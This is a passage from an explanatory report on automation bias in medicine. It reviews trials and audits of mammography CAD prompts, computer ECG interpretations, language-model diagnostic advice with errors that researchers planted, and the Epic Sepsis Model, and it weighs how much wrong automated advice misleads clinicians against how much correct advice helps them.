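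In the trial, CAD had its clearest effect on decisions about healthy women whose films it left unmarked. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these women when reading without CAD and 9.7% when reading with it. They evidently treated the absence of prompts as information, which helps when the woman is healthy.

### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

Taylor's cases included only four or five cancers with no prompt at all. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) considered this too few, so for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* they assembled 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, and ImageChecker had failed on 20 of these, leaving 9 unmarked and marking only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from Taylor's trial judged the cases with CAD. The researchers had not planned a comparison, but these readers recalled so few of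 the cancers (52%) that the team had 19 other readers judge the same films without CAD.

| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Six of the more experienced readers looked at the films again, knowing where each cancer was, and the team concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible. Of the remaining unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33% with CAD and 54% without it, still a large and statistically significant difference.

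Chance did not decide who read with CAD, because the team designed the second half of the experiment only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly. They may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. As a rough correction, the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers can stand for this general difference between the groups. That leaves about 12 of the 21 points on unmarked cancers as the effect of the missing prompts. (The group with CAD had twice as many radiologists, so a lack of qualifications is an unlikely explanation.)

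The test set was also unusual because ImageChecker failed on two-thirds of the cancers in it, compared with about 30% in the original trial, and nobody told the readers. Ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful this time because fewer of them were distracting. The result is good evidence that experts can fail to notice a rise in CAD's failure rate, but it exaggerates the harm CAD would do in ordinary use.

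*Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes an experiment by Bin Zheng and colleagues that avoided the problem of unequal groups. Seven radiologists read the same mammograms under five conditions, once without prompts and four times with prompts whose accuracy the researchers had altered. When the prompts were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas. This makes it more plausible that Lehman's 107 radiologists had lower sensitivity with CAD partly because they depended on it.

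### The best readers and the hardest cancers

CAD may also affect good and weak readers differently. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) tested this by reanalysing Taylor's data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They scored each reader's performance without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect reader scores 1 and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD, then used regression to estimate how CAD changed the chance of a recall for each combination of reader and cancer.

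CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 lower-scoring readers on the 45 easier cancers by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). It lowered the sensitivity of the 6 best readers on the 15 harder cancers by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). The lower-scoring readers made about 1,980 decisions about the easier cancers, so their small gain amounts to 32 more correct decisions. The best readers made only 90 decisions about the harder cancers, so their larger loss amounts to 13 fewer correct decisions. Together, these changes give a net gain of 19, close to the net gain of 17 in the whole trial.

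A simple explanation for this pattern is that ImageChecker had marked only 4 of the 15 hard cancers, so on these films it mostly gave false prompts or none. The weaker readers recalled just 29% of the hard cancers without CAD, so they had few correct recalls to lose. The best readers recalled 40%, presumably based on faint signs that they could easily come to doubt.

But Povyakalo and colleagues drew the lines between groups after seeing where CAD seemed to help and harm, which makes a striking contrast more likely. The six readers were also placed in the top group because they did well in the session without CAD, and people chosen for one good result tend to do worse the next time. The team thought this had little influence because readers' scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. But if the six readers' whole lead on the hard cancers had been luck, they would have dropped from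 40% to about 29% in the other session even if CAD had no effect, which is most of the fall. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that CAD harmed the best readers, but a new experiment is needed to test this. The evidence that correct and incorrect output push readers in opposite directions is stronger.

### What readers made of the prompts

Sociologists from the same project watched readers in trial sessions and ordinary screening for about a month in total. They filmed the readers and asked them to think aloud. Readers wanted to know why the software had put a prompt in a particular place. They might decide that it had reacted to overlapping tissue, for example, and dismiss the prompt. If they found no explanation, they said so. Over time, they formed an idea of what the software would mark and came to expect certain prompts before seeing them.

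The readers also used prompts to help decide whether to recall a patient. One reader, looking at the mammogram of a woman with dense breasts, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" but that she would now probably recall the patient. Other readers took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall.

A later analysis of 5,839 of the trial's written reports supports these observations. In the reports, readers had noted which spots worried them and how much. According to Alberdi and colleagues, readers judged the same cancer more suspicious when CAD had marked it, and were less likely to notice an unmarked cancer or to consider it malignant. About 13.5% of the correct recalls were based on the wrong spot, with or without CAD.

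Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to be reassured by the absence of a warning when the machine has missed something. Researchers studying pilots distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no warning came. In mammography, a reader makes the first kind of error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt, and the second by clearing a woman with cancer because her film is unmarked.

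Alberdi and colleagues offer three explanations for the errors of omission. Readers may search an unmarked film less thoroughly. They may notice something doubtful, find no prompt on it, and decide that it is harmless. Or they may become less willing to recall a woman on their first reading because they know they can reconsider after seeing the software's prompts. In that case, a reader could follow the maker's instructions and still miss a cancer she would have caught without CAD. Observations of readers best support the second explanation, and the researchers found no evidence of the first in their own studies. Training readers to search more carefully would not help someone who has already seen the cancer and decided it was harmless.

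The second habit is partly rational, but an unmarked film should seldom change a reader's decision. In Taylor's trial, CAD left no marks on about 1 in 13 of the cancers and 1 in 6 of the healthy women, so an unmarked film should roughly halve the odds that a woman has cancer. If a reader thinks the chance of cancer is 10% and CAD then leaves the film unmarked, the chance falls to a little under 5%. That is about the same as for the average recalled woman in the worked example, so the reader should still recall this woman. The absence of marks is even weaker evidence when the sign is faint, because CAD most often misses faint cancers.

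### Wrong statements on an ECG

In *The effects of computer-assisted electrocardiographic interpretation on physicians' diagnostic decisions* (1995), Steven Hillson and colleagues gave 40 primary care doctors ten short case histories, each with an ECG. Half of the doctors also saw a computer program's reading of the ECGs. Those doctors worked faster and agreed with the program's reading more often than the others, including when it was wrong.

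Theodore Tsai, Douglas Fridsma and Guido Gatti separately measured how much a computer's ECG readings helped and harmed doctors' interpretations in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003). Thirty residents (doctors in specialist training) interpreted 23 ECGs with and without the computer's reading.

| Findings interpreted correctly | Without the reading | With the reading |
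|---|---|---|
| All findings | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| Where the program was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Where the program was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The program's correct readings helped residents by 15 points, and its wrong ones hurt them by about 8, though that loss could be due to chance. On these figures, residents would benefit overall as long as the program was right more than about 36% of the time, a very low threshold. This is a good argument for giving inexperienced doctors the program's reading even though it sometimes misleads them.

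When the program misread a tracing, the residents made the same mistake in 67.7% of cases if they had seen its reading and in 34.6% if they had not. About half of their agreement with wrong advice would therefore have occurred anyway, because the tracings the program misread also misled the residents. Without a comparison group, an auditor cannot separate this agreement from agreement caused by the advice.

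A wrong computer reading can change a doctor's treatment decision without changing their interpretation of the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave residents the same ECG and showed some of them a wrong computer reading. The reading did not affect how they interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who agreed that the ECG showed too little blood reaching the heart, 54% of those who saw the reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. The residents may have taken the reading as support for a view they already held. The study used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may not apply to others, but the result is a strong reason to measure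 doctors' treatment decisions as well as their interpretations.

### Wrong ratings from a supposed AI

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues studied the same question in mammography. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard American scale and showed them a suggested rating for each. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves but presented them as the output of a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

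| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that he had expected less experienced radiologists to follow wrong suggestions but was surprised that the veterans did too. The effects in his study were much larger than in Taylor's trial, partly because the advice was different. A CAD prompt leaves the radiologist to decide what a spot is, whereas Dratsch's system suggested the final rating. Another reason is that the table compares right advice with wrong advice, so the differences combine the help from one with the harm from the other. The study had no group that read unaided, so it is unknown how much of the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists was harm from wrong advice.

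Experience protected readers in Dratsch's experiment, while in Povyakalo's analysis of Taylor's trial the most skilled readers were hurt most. The two findings are compatible. Dratsch's groups performed about equally well when the advice was right, so all of them could do much worse when it was wrong, and the most experienced readers had more confidence or knowledge to help them resist it. In Taylor's trial, the weaker readers rarely found the hard cancers even without advice, so wrong advice could not make them miss many more.

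### Wrong answers from language models

Language models such as ChatGPT can also supply an argument for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six answers.

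About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the GPT-4o answers, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given error-free answers scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The first group named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%. Only three of the second group's six answers contained errors, so the loss on those three cases was probably nearer 28 points in reasoning score. GPT-4o is now old, but that hardly matters because the researchers planted the errors.

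Wrong advice still affected these doctors after the course, though the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. The trial also had no group working without the model, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy well below the unaided level. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

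Developers often propose a different safeguard, having the model cite its sources so that the doctor can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers of a model called CORA with the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, the doctor could change their own.

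With CORA's advice, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They accepted good advice about as often as they rejected bad advice. When they had been wrong and CORA right, which happened 171 times, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and CORA wrong, which happened 48 times, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Their accuracy improved overall because the first situation was much more common.

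In those 48 decisions, doctors who thought that none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one passage did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). Convincing citations probably explain part of this difference. But the researchers did not decide at random which wrong answers had persuasive citations, and a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the passages. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to attach good and bad citations to the same wrong answers.

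The harm in these experiments depends on how often the advice is wrong, and newer models are wrong less often. In one of Chanda's tests without doctors, CORA answered 93.0% of questions correctly when it ran on GPT-5, a stronger model than the one the doctors used. Better accuracy gives doctors fewer chances to be misled, but *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which presents a safety test for medical AI, points out that it can also make them more likely to accept the remaining errors without noticing them. The British readers who failed to notice that CAD was missing more cancers are a small example. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how vigilant a doctor remains after a thousand correct answers in a row.

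The order in which doctors see advice may matter too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which doctors deferred more to a language model when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. This supports the old instruction to read the mammogram before looking at the prompts, and it counts against printing a diagnosis at the top of an ECG. But in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources whether they consulted the AI first or second. Both results can be true, because more deference improves accuracy when the advice is usually right.

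Less experienced doctors usually have the most to gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of that gain.

Doctors also ignore good advice, as the readers with 279 correct prompts did. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 performed well on its own, but doctors who could use it did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources. Studies therefore need to count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI in which pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of 5,264 readings, and made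 the opposite change less often.

Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring but narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to identify from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help, and it did little better than guessing. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how doctors would have responded to a wrong but plausible assessment.

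### Working without the AI again

Advice may also affect the decisions that doctors make without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The study compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, 1,443 in all.

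Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before exposure to AI and 22.4% after, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the decrease "points to a genuine change in behavior", and Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that over-reliance on AI probably contributed.

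The study was observational, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might explain the result. For instance, if doctors used the AI for patients they expected to have adenomas, the detection rate among the rest would fall even if the doctors' skills had not changed. The centres may also have become busier, leaving less time for each examination.

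If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than a skill. A doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. She could more easily stop searching every fold of the bowel herself, because the AI usually draws a box around anything suspicious. A lost habit should return after a few weeks of work without the AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could distinguish the two by following the same doctors for several months after switching the AI off.

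## What error audits found in computer ECG readings and a sepsis score

Auditors have to find a program's errors among its past outputs, because nobody plants errors in ordinary care. They then search each patient's medical record to see whether a doctor caught the mistake and what treatment followed.

### False atrial fibrillation

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating. Blood clots can form there and cause a stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. On an ECG, the heartbeat is irregular and the P wave, a small bump before each normal beat, is missing. A program that fails to detect faint P waves can report atrial fibrillation in someone who has only a few extra beats.

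Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, collected 2,298 ECGs that a program had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), which came from 382 of the 1,085 patients (35%). The percentage is higher for patients, probably because those who really have atrial fibrillation get many ECGs, and each correct reading adds to the ECG total.

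For 92 of the 382 patients (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the error. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, which is hard to disprove because it comes and goes, so a later normal ECG does not rule it out.

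Later audits in other settings found fewer false readings:

| | Bogun (hospital) | Bae (hospital) | Lindow (primary care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer readings of atrial fibrillation | 2,298 | 938 | 988 |
| Wrong | 442 (19%) | 98 (10%) | 89 (9%) |
| Errors left uncorrected | 92 of 382 patients (24%) | 17 of 217 readings (8%) | 36 of 77 patients (47%) |

In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012) had two cardiologists re-read all 10,279 ECGs they collected, regardless of the program's reading. This let them also count the cases of atrial fibrillation the program had missed, which was not possible with Bogun's design. The program missed 119 cases and falsely reported 98, which together make up the 217 errors in the table. Its sensitivity was about 88% and its specificity about 99%.

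Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, audited 31 Swedish primary care centres over six months. The program was wrong in 7% of its readings of atrial fibrillation and 34% of its readings of atrial flutter, a related rhythm that doctors treat with the same anticoagulants. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None had a major bleed, and five later received a correct diagnosis.

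The Swedish doctors left the most errors uncorrected, although their program made the fewest. They had less training in reading ECGs than hospital specialists, and in all nine cases where one of them asked a cardiologist, the cardiologist corrected the reading. About half the patients had come for a routine visit and only 3% because of palpitations, so the doctors often had only the tracing to check the printout against. Doctors may also stop checking a program that is right 91% of the time, but the audit cannot separate that effect from inexperience.

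### Seven programs on the same recordings

Bogun, Bae and Lindow each audited a different maker's program on different patients, so the error rates they found do not show which program is best. In *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs*, J. De Bie, who worked for the maker Mortara, and three doctors at the University of Bologna compared seven manufacturers' programs on the same ECGs. Because makers do not release their programs for comparison on stored data, they converted digital ECGs back into electrical signals and played them into each manufacturer's machine, as if it were connected to the patient. Most of the ECGs were consecutive recordings from ordinary hospital work. Cardiologists reviewed those on which the programs disagreed.

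| | ECGs showing it | Missed | False alarms among the other ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal rhythm | 242 of 2,123 | 7.5–12.0% | 2.1–5.5% |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 183 of 2,123 | 2.7–9.9% | 0.7–4.4% |
| Other abnormal rhythms | 59 of 2,123 | 30.5–55.9% | 1.5–3.0% |
| Possible acute coronary syndrome | 122 of 1,954 | over 50% | 0.1–1.6% |

(Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, which includes heart attacks.)

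The programs recognised a normal rhythm well, which 89% of the ECGs showed, but were much weaker on the rarer rhythms. The program that missed the fewest of these also raised the most false alarms. By the table's figures, its reports of a rarer rhythm would have been correct roughly 41 times and wrong roughly 62 times. A doctor who has come to trust the program after hundreds of normal tracings would be badly mistaken to trust it as much when it reports an unusual rhythm.

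Error rates also differ by manufacturer. Of the 1,940 ECGs without atrial fibrillation or flutter, the best program would have wrongly reported one of these rhythms in about 14 and the worst in about 85. Hospitals cannot use these results to choose a machine because the programs are identified only by letter.

For coronary syndromes, the question was whether a technician should fetch a doctor at once. One program raised almost no false alarms but missed about three-quarters of the ECGs that most of the cardiologists wanted a doctor to see promptly. The true miss rates are probably higher, because the cardiologists did not look at most of the ECGs that no program had flagged. The cardiologists' judgement was also an uncertain standard, since one of them wanted prompt review about twice as often as a colleague in the same department.

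Studies of confirmed heart attacks avoid some of that uncertainty. They concern STEMI, a heart attack that typically raises part of the ECG called the ST segment and needs immediate treatment to reopen an artery. In an Ohio study that NEJM Clinician summarises, ECG programs in ambulances flagged 58 of 100 patients whom doctors then treated for STEMI. Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG computer interpretation errors* cites a study of emergency STEMI activations in which the program did not label 44.6% of the first ECGs as STEMI. Doctors took longer to call the treatment team for those patients. The main fault was in the official criteria for STEMI, which the program had usually applied correctly.

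### Can a "normal" reading wait?

The American Heart Association recommends that a doctor interpret the ECG of anyone with chest pain within ten minutes of arrival. In a busy emergency department, staff therefore often interrupt doctors with tracings from triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency. In *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* (2017), Hughes, Lewis and colleagues asked whether tracings that the computer labels normal could wait for a doctor's review.

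Hughes's team collected 855 triage ECGs at the University of North Carolina, of which the program had classified 222 as normal. A cardiologist disagreed with 13 of those 222 readings. Two emergency doctors then reviewed the 13 ECGs without knowing the purpose of the study, and one of them would have sent one patient straight to a bed. That patient went home and had a normal stress test the next day, according to REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs*. The team suggested that it may be safe to stop immediately reviewing ECGs that the program reads as normal.

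The study was too small to establish that. One important error in 222 readings is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. REBEL EM notes that the researchers needed 379 normal readings to reach the precision they wanted, and that the sample included only five STEMIs. If a program calls 4% of STEMIs normal, a study with five STEMIs has about a four in five chance of including none of these errors.

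A larger study pointed the same way as Hughes's. Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*, examined 2,275 triage ECGs. Cardiologists disagreed with about 3% of the readings, and none of these patients received a diagnosis of STEMI or acute coronary syndrome, as DiFabio and Patel report in *If the Computer Says Nay, May You Safely Delay?*

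Critics have a more basic objection, which larger studies alone would not answer: the standard should not be a cardiologist's reading of the ECG. In *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG*, McLaren argues that studies should judge the program by what happened to the patient. He describes a 50-year-old with an hour of chest pain whose ECG the program called normal. The emergency doctor recognised a blocked artery at once, and a catheter study showed a 99% blockage. A cardiologist who later read the ECG without knowing about the blockage saw only nonspecific changes. McLaren argues that a study using that reading as its standard would have counted the program's "normal" as safe. A similar case appears in a Canadian study by Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*. One patient's final diagnosis was STEMI, but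 the cardiologist had read her ECG as normal, and the researchers still judged normal readings to be safe.

McLaren is right about the standard. His own team started from the outcome, looking back at patients who had needed emergency treatment for a blocked artery. According to JournalFeed, the program had called the first ECG normal in 16 of 394 patients (4.1%), and emergency doctors had spotted the problem immediately in 6 of those 16.

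Both sides' figures can be true, because Hughes measured the share of normal readings that missed an emergency, while McLaren measured the share of emergencies that the program read as normal. Suppose a hospital records 10,000 triage ECGs and the rates from both studies apply. The program calls 2,600 of them normal, including two or three of the 57 STEMIs. If doctors look at all 2,600 immediately, they will spot about one of those missed STEMIs, so 2,600 interruptions will lead to faster treatment for one patient. The real yield is probably higher, because McLaren points out that his count leaves out blocked arteries without the classic STEMI pattern. For a patient with chest pain, the check is well worth a few seconds of a doctor's time. The case for waiting is better for patients without chest pain, the group that Tabner, Jones and colleagues chose for a British pilot study.

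The choice of program could also matter here. In De Bie's comparison, 10 of the 122 ECGs that cardiologists wanted a doctor to see promptly were called "normal" by at least one program. One program accounted for nine of the ten.

### Over-reading and its limits

Cardiologists responded to these errors by insisting that physicians check the computer's readings. In 2002, Corabian found no conclusive evidence that a program could replace a skilled reader, although the best programs might match people in recognising normal ECGs. Paul Kligfield, senior author of a study of rhythm errors, said in a NewYork-Presbyterian hospital statement that checking by a physician "remains mandatory". De Bie and his co-authors agree, citing Smulyan's review *The computerized ECG: friend and foe* (2019).

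This policy depends on a competent reader seeing the tracing before anyone acts on the printout, which often doesn't happen. Many hospitals send ECGs electronically to a central cardiology service, and the confirmed report may arrive hours later, after the doctor at the bedside has started treatment. In primary care, the person checking the computer's reading is usually a generalist, and Lindow's audit shows how many errors remain after that review. Critics also believe that the constant interruptions of immediate review cause distraction and decision fatigue. The triage studies did not measure that harm, so nobody can yet weigh it against the heart attacks that immediate review catches.

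Lindow and colleagues propose having experts check ECGs where an error would do the most harm. In Sweden, every patient who starts an anticoagulant goes to a special clinic, where skilled readers could check the ECG first. By re-reading a small fraction of the region's 15,799 ECGs, they would have had the chance to catch the errors for all 12 wrongly treated patients. This seems a better use of scarce expertise than asking every family doctor to become an ECG specialist.

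ECG programs have remained in use despite such errors partly because they are most accurate on the most common task and an expert can check a statement against the tracing on the same page within seconds. They also save time. Lindow and colleagues report that doctors in Hillson's experiment needed 25% less time per ECG when they had the computer's reading. The audits also found few serious injuries, and Bae's team reported no lasting harm from the uncorrected errors.

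Over-reading also protects the program's reputation. When the doctor is formally responsible for the final reading, an uncorrected error looks like the doctor's failure, and the hospital has little reason to ask whether another maker's program would have avoided it. Makers also face little outside pressure. A 2003 international standard included a method for testing how well programs identify rhythms, but its 2011 replacement dropped the specific test methods.

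### A sepsis score inside the records system

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records more than half of American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from data already in the record, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Like ECG programs, the model came with a system that hospitals had bought for another purpose, but Epic also paid hospitals to adopt it. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Transparency* (2025), a university teaching case, asks whether Epic should have disclosed those payments.

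The first large outside test came three years after the release. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong's team found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

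| Stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of the alerts were correct. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

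Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way is trained to predict what doctors have already noticed. Singh's team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted, because an alert at that point gives clinicians no new information.

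A second Michigan study, in 2024, supported this explanation. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the score sorted patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, 62% before they met the criteria for sepsis and 53%, barely better than chance, before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' existing concern about sepsis.

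Epic replied in 2021 that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The point about the threshold is weak, because a higher one would reduce false alarms but increase the share of missed cases, which was already 67%, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on any threshold. The argument about the 183 patients is fairer, but like R2's count of marked cancers, it depends on someone acting on every correct alert.

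### The second version, counted two ways

In 2022 Epic released a new version that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Epic reported more timely alerts and fewer false alarms at the hospitals using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. But in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still running the old version, so the 2021 audit remained relevant to them.

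Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The old version ran silently in the background for comparison. The new one was better everywhere, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had shown any suspicion of sepsis. For each system they then set the threshold that would catch 60% of cases:

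| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss many cases that Michigan catches at 14. The bottom row matters as much because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, following Epic's advice not to use scores from that hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

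These figures treat each hospital stay as one prediction, but staff receive alerts hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays both ways in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They first used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for those with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for each true one. They then tested, for every hour, whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

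The second analysis is closer to what a nurse experiences, but the hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. In Wong's study, the hourly results fell between those of the two analyses, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

Wong's team recommends temporarily silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden. When Tuttle's team simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct. The drop probably overstates the harm, since a nurse already watching a patient closely after the first alert has less need of the second. Some hospitals had already switched off the first version's alerts entirely, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

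### The errors a tool prevents

An audit of false readings can identify patients the program harmed but not those it helped. In Bogun's study, 703 patients had only correct readings of atrial fibrillation. Some of their doctors would have overlooked it without the printout, but the records don't show which ones. If the program prevented a missed diagnosis in 1 in 18 of these patients, it helped as many people as the 39 who received the wrong treatment. The audit also can't show how many of the 92 uncorrected errors the doctors would have made without the program. In Tsai's experiment, about half of the residents' agreement with wrong readings would have occurred even if they hadn't seen those readings.

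Sepsis alerts can also change the data that researchers use to judge them. Wong's 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so a doubtful case can count as sepsis and make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. Tuttle's team avoided the problem by keeping the scores hidden from staff, but this meant their study could not measure any benefit to patients.

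Researchers need a comparison group to measure benefit. In 2021 a team at MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University reported a randomised project in which emergency doctors and pharmacists received Epic's sepsis warnings. The results were favourable, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, but they appeared only months after the Michigan audit found that the model predicted sepsis poorly. Both findings could be right, because a mediocre score may still speed up treatment where a pharmacist is ready to act on it, but may only be a nuisance on a ward where nobody has that job.

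## Trials and surveys of clinical decision rules

Stiell's team in Ottawa compared care with and without their ankle rules, which fit on a pocket card, before urging other hospitals to adopt them. Between 1992 and 1995 they published four studies of the rules, with more than 15,000 patients.

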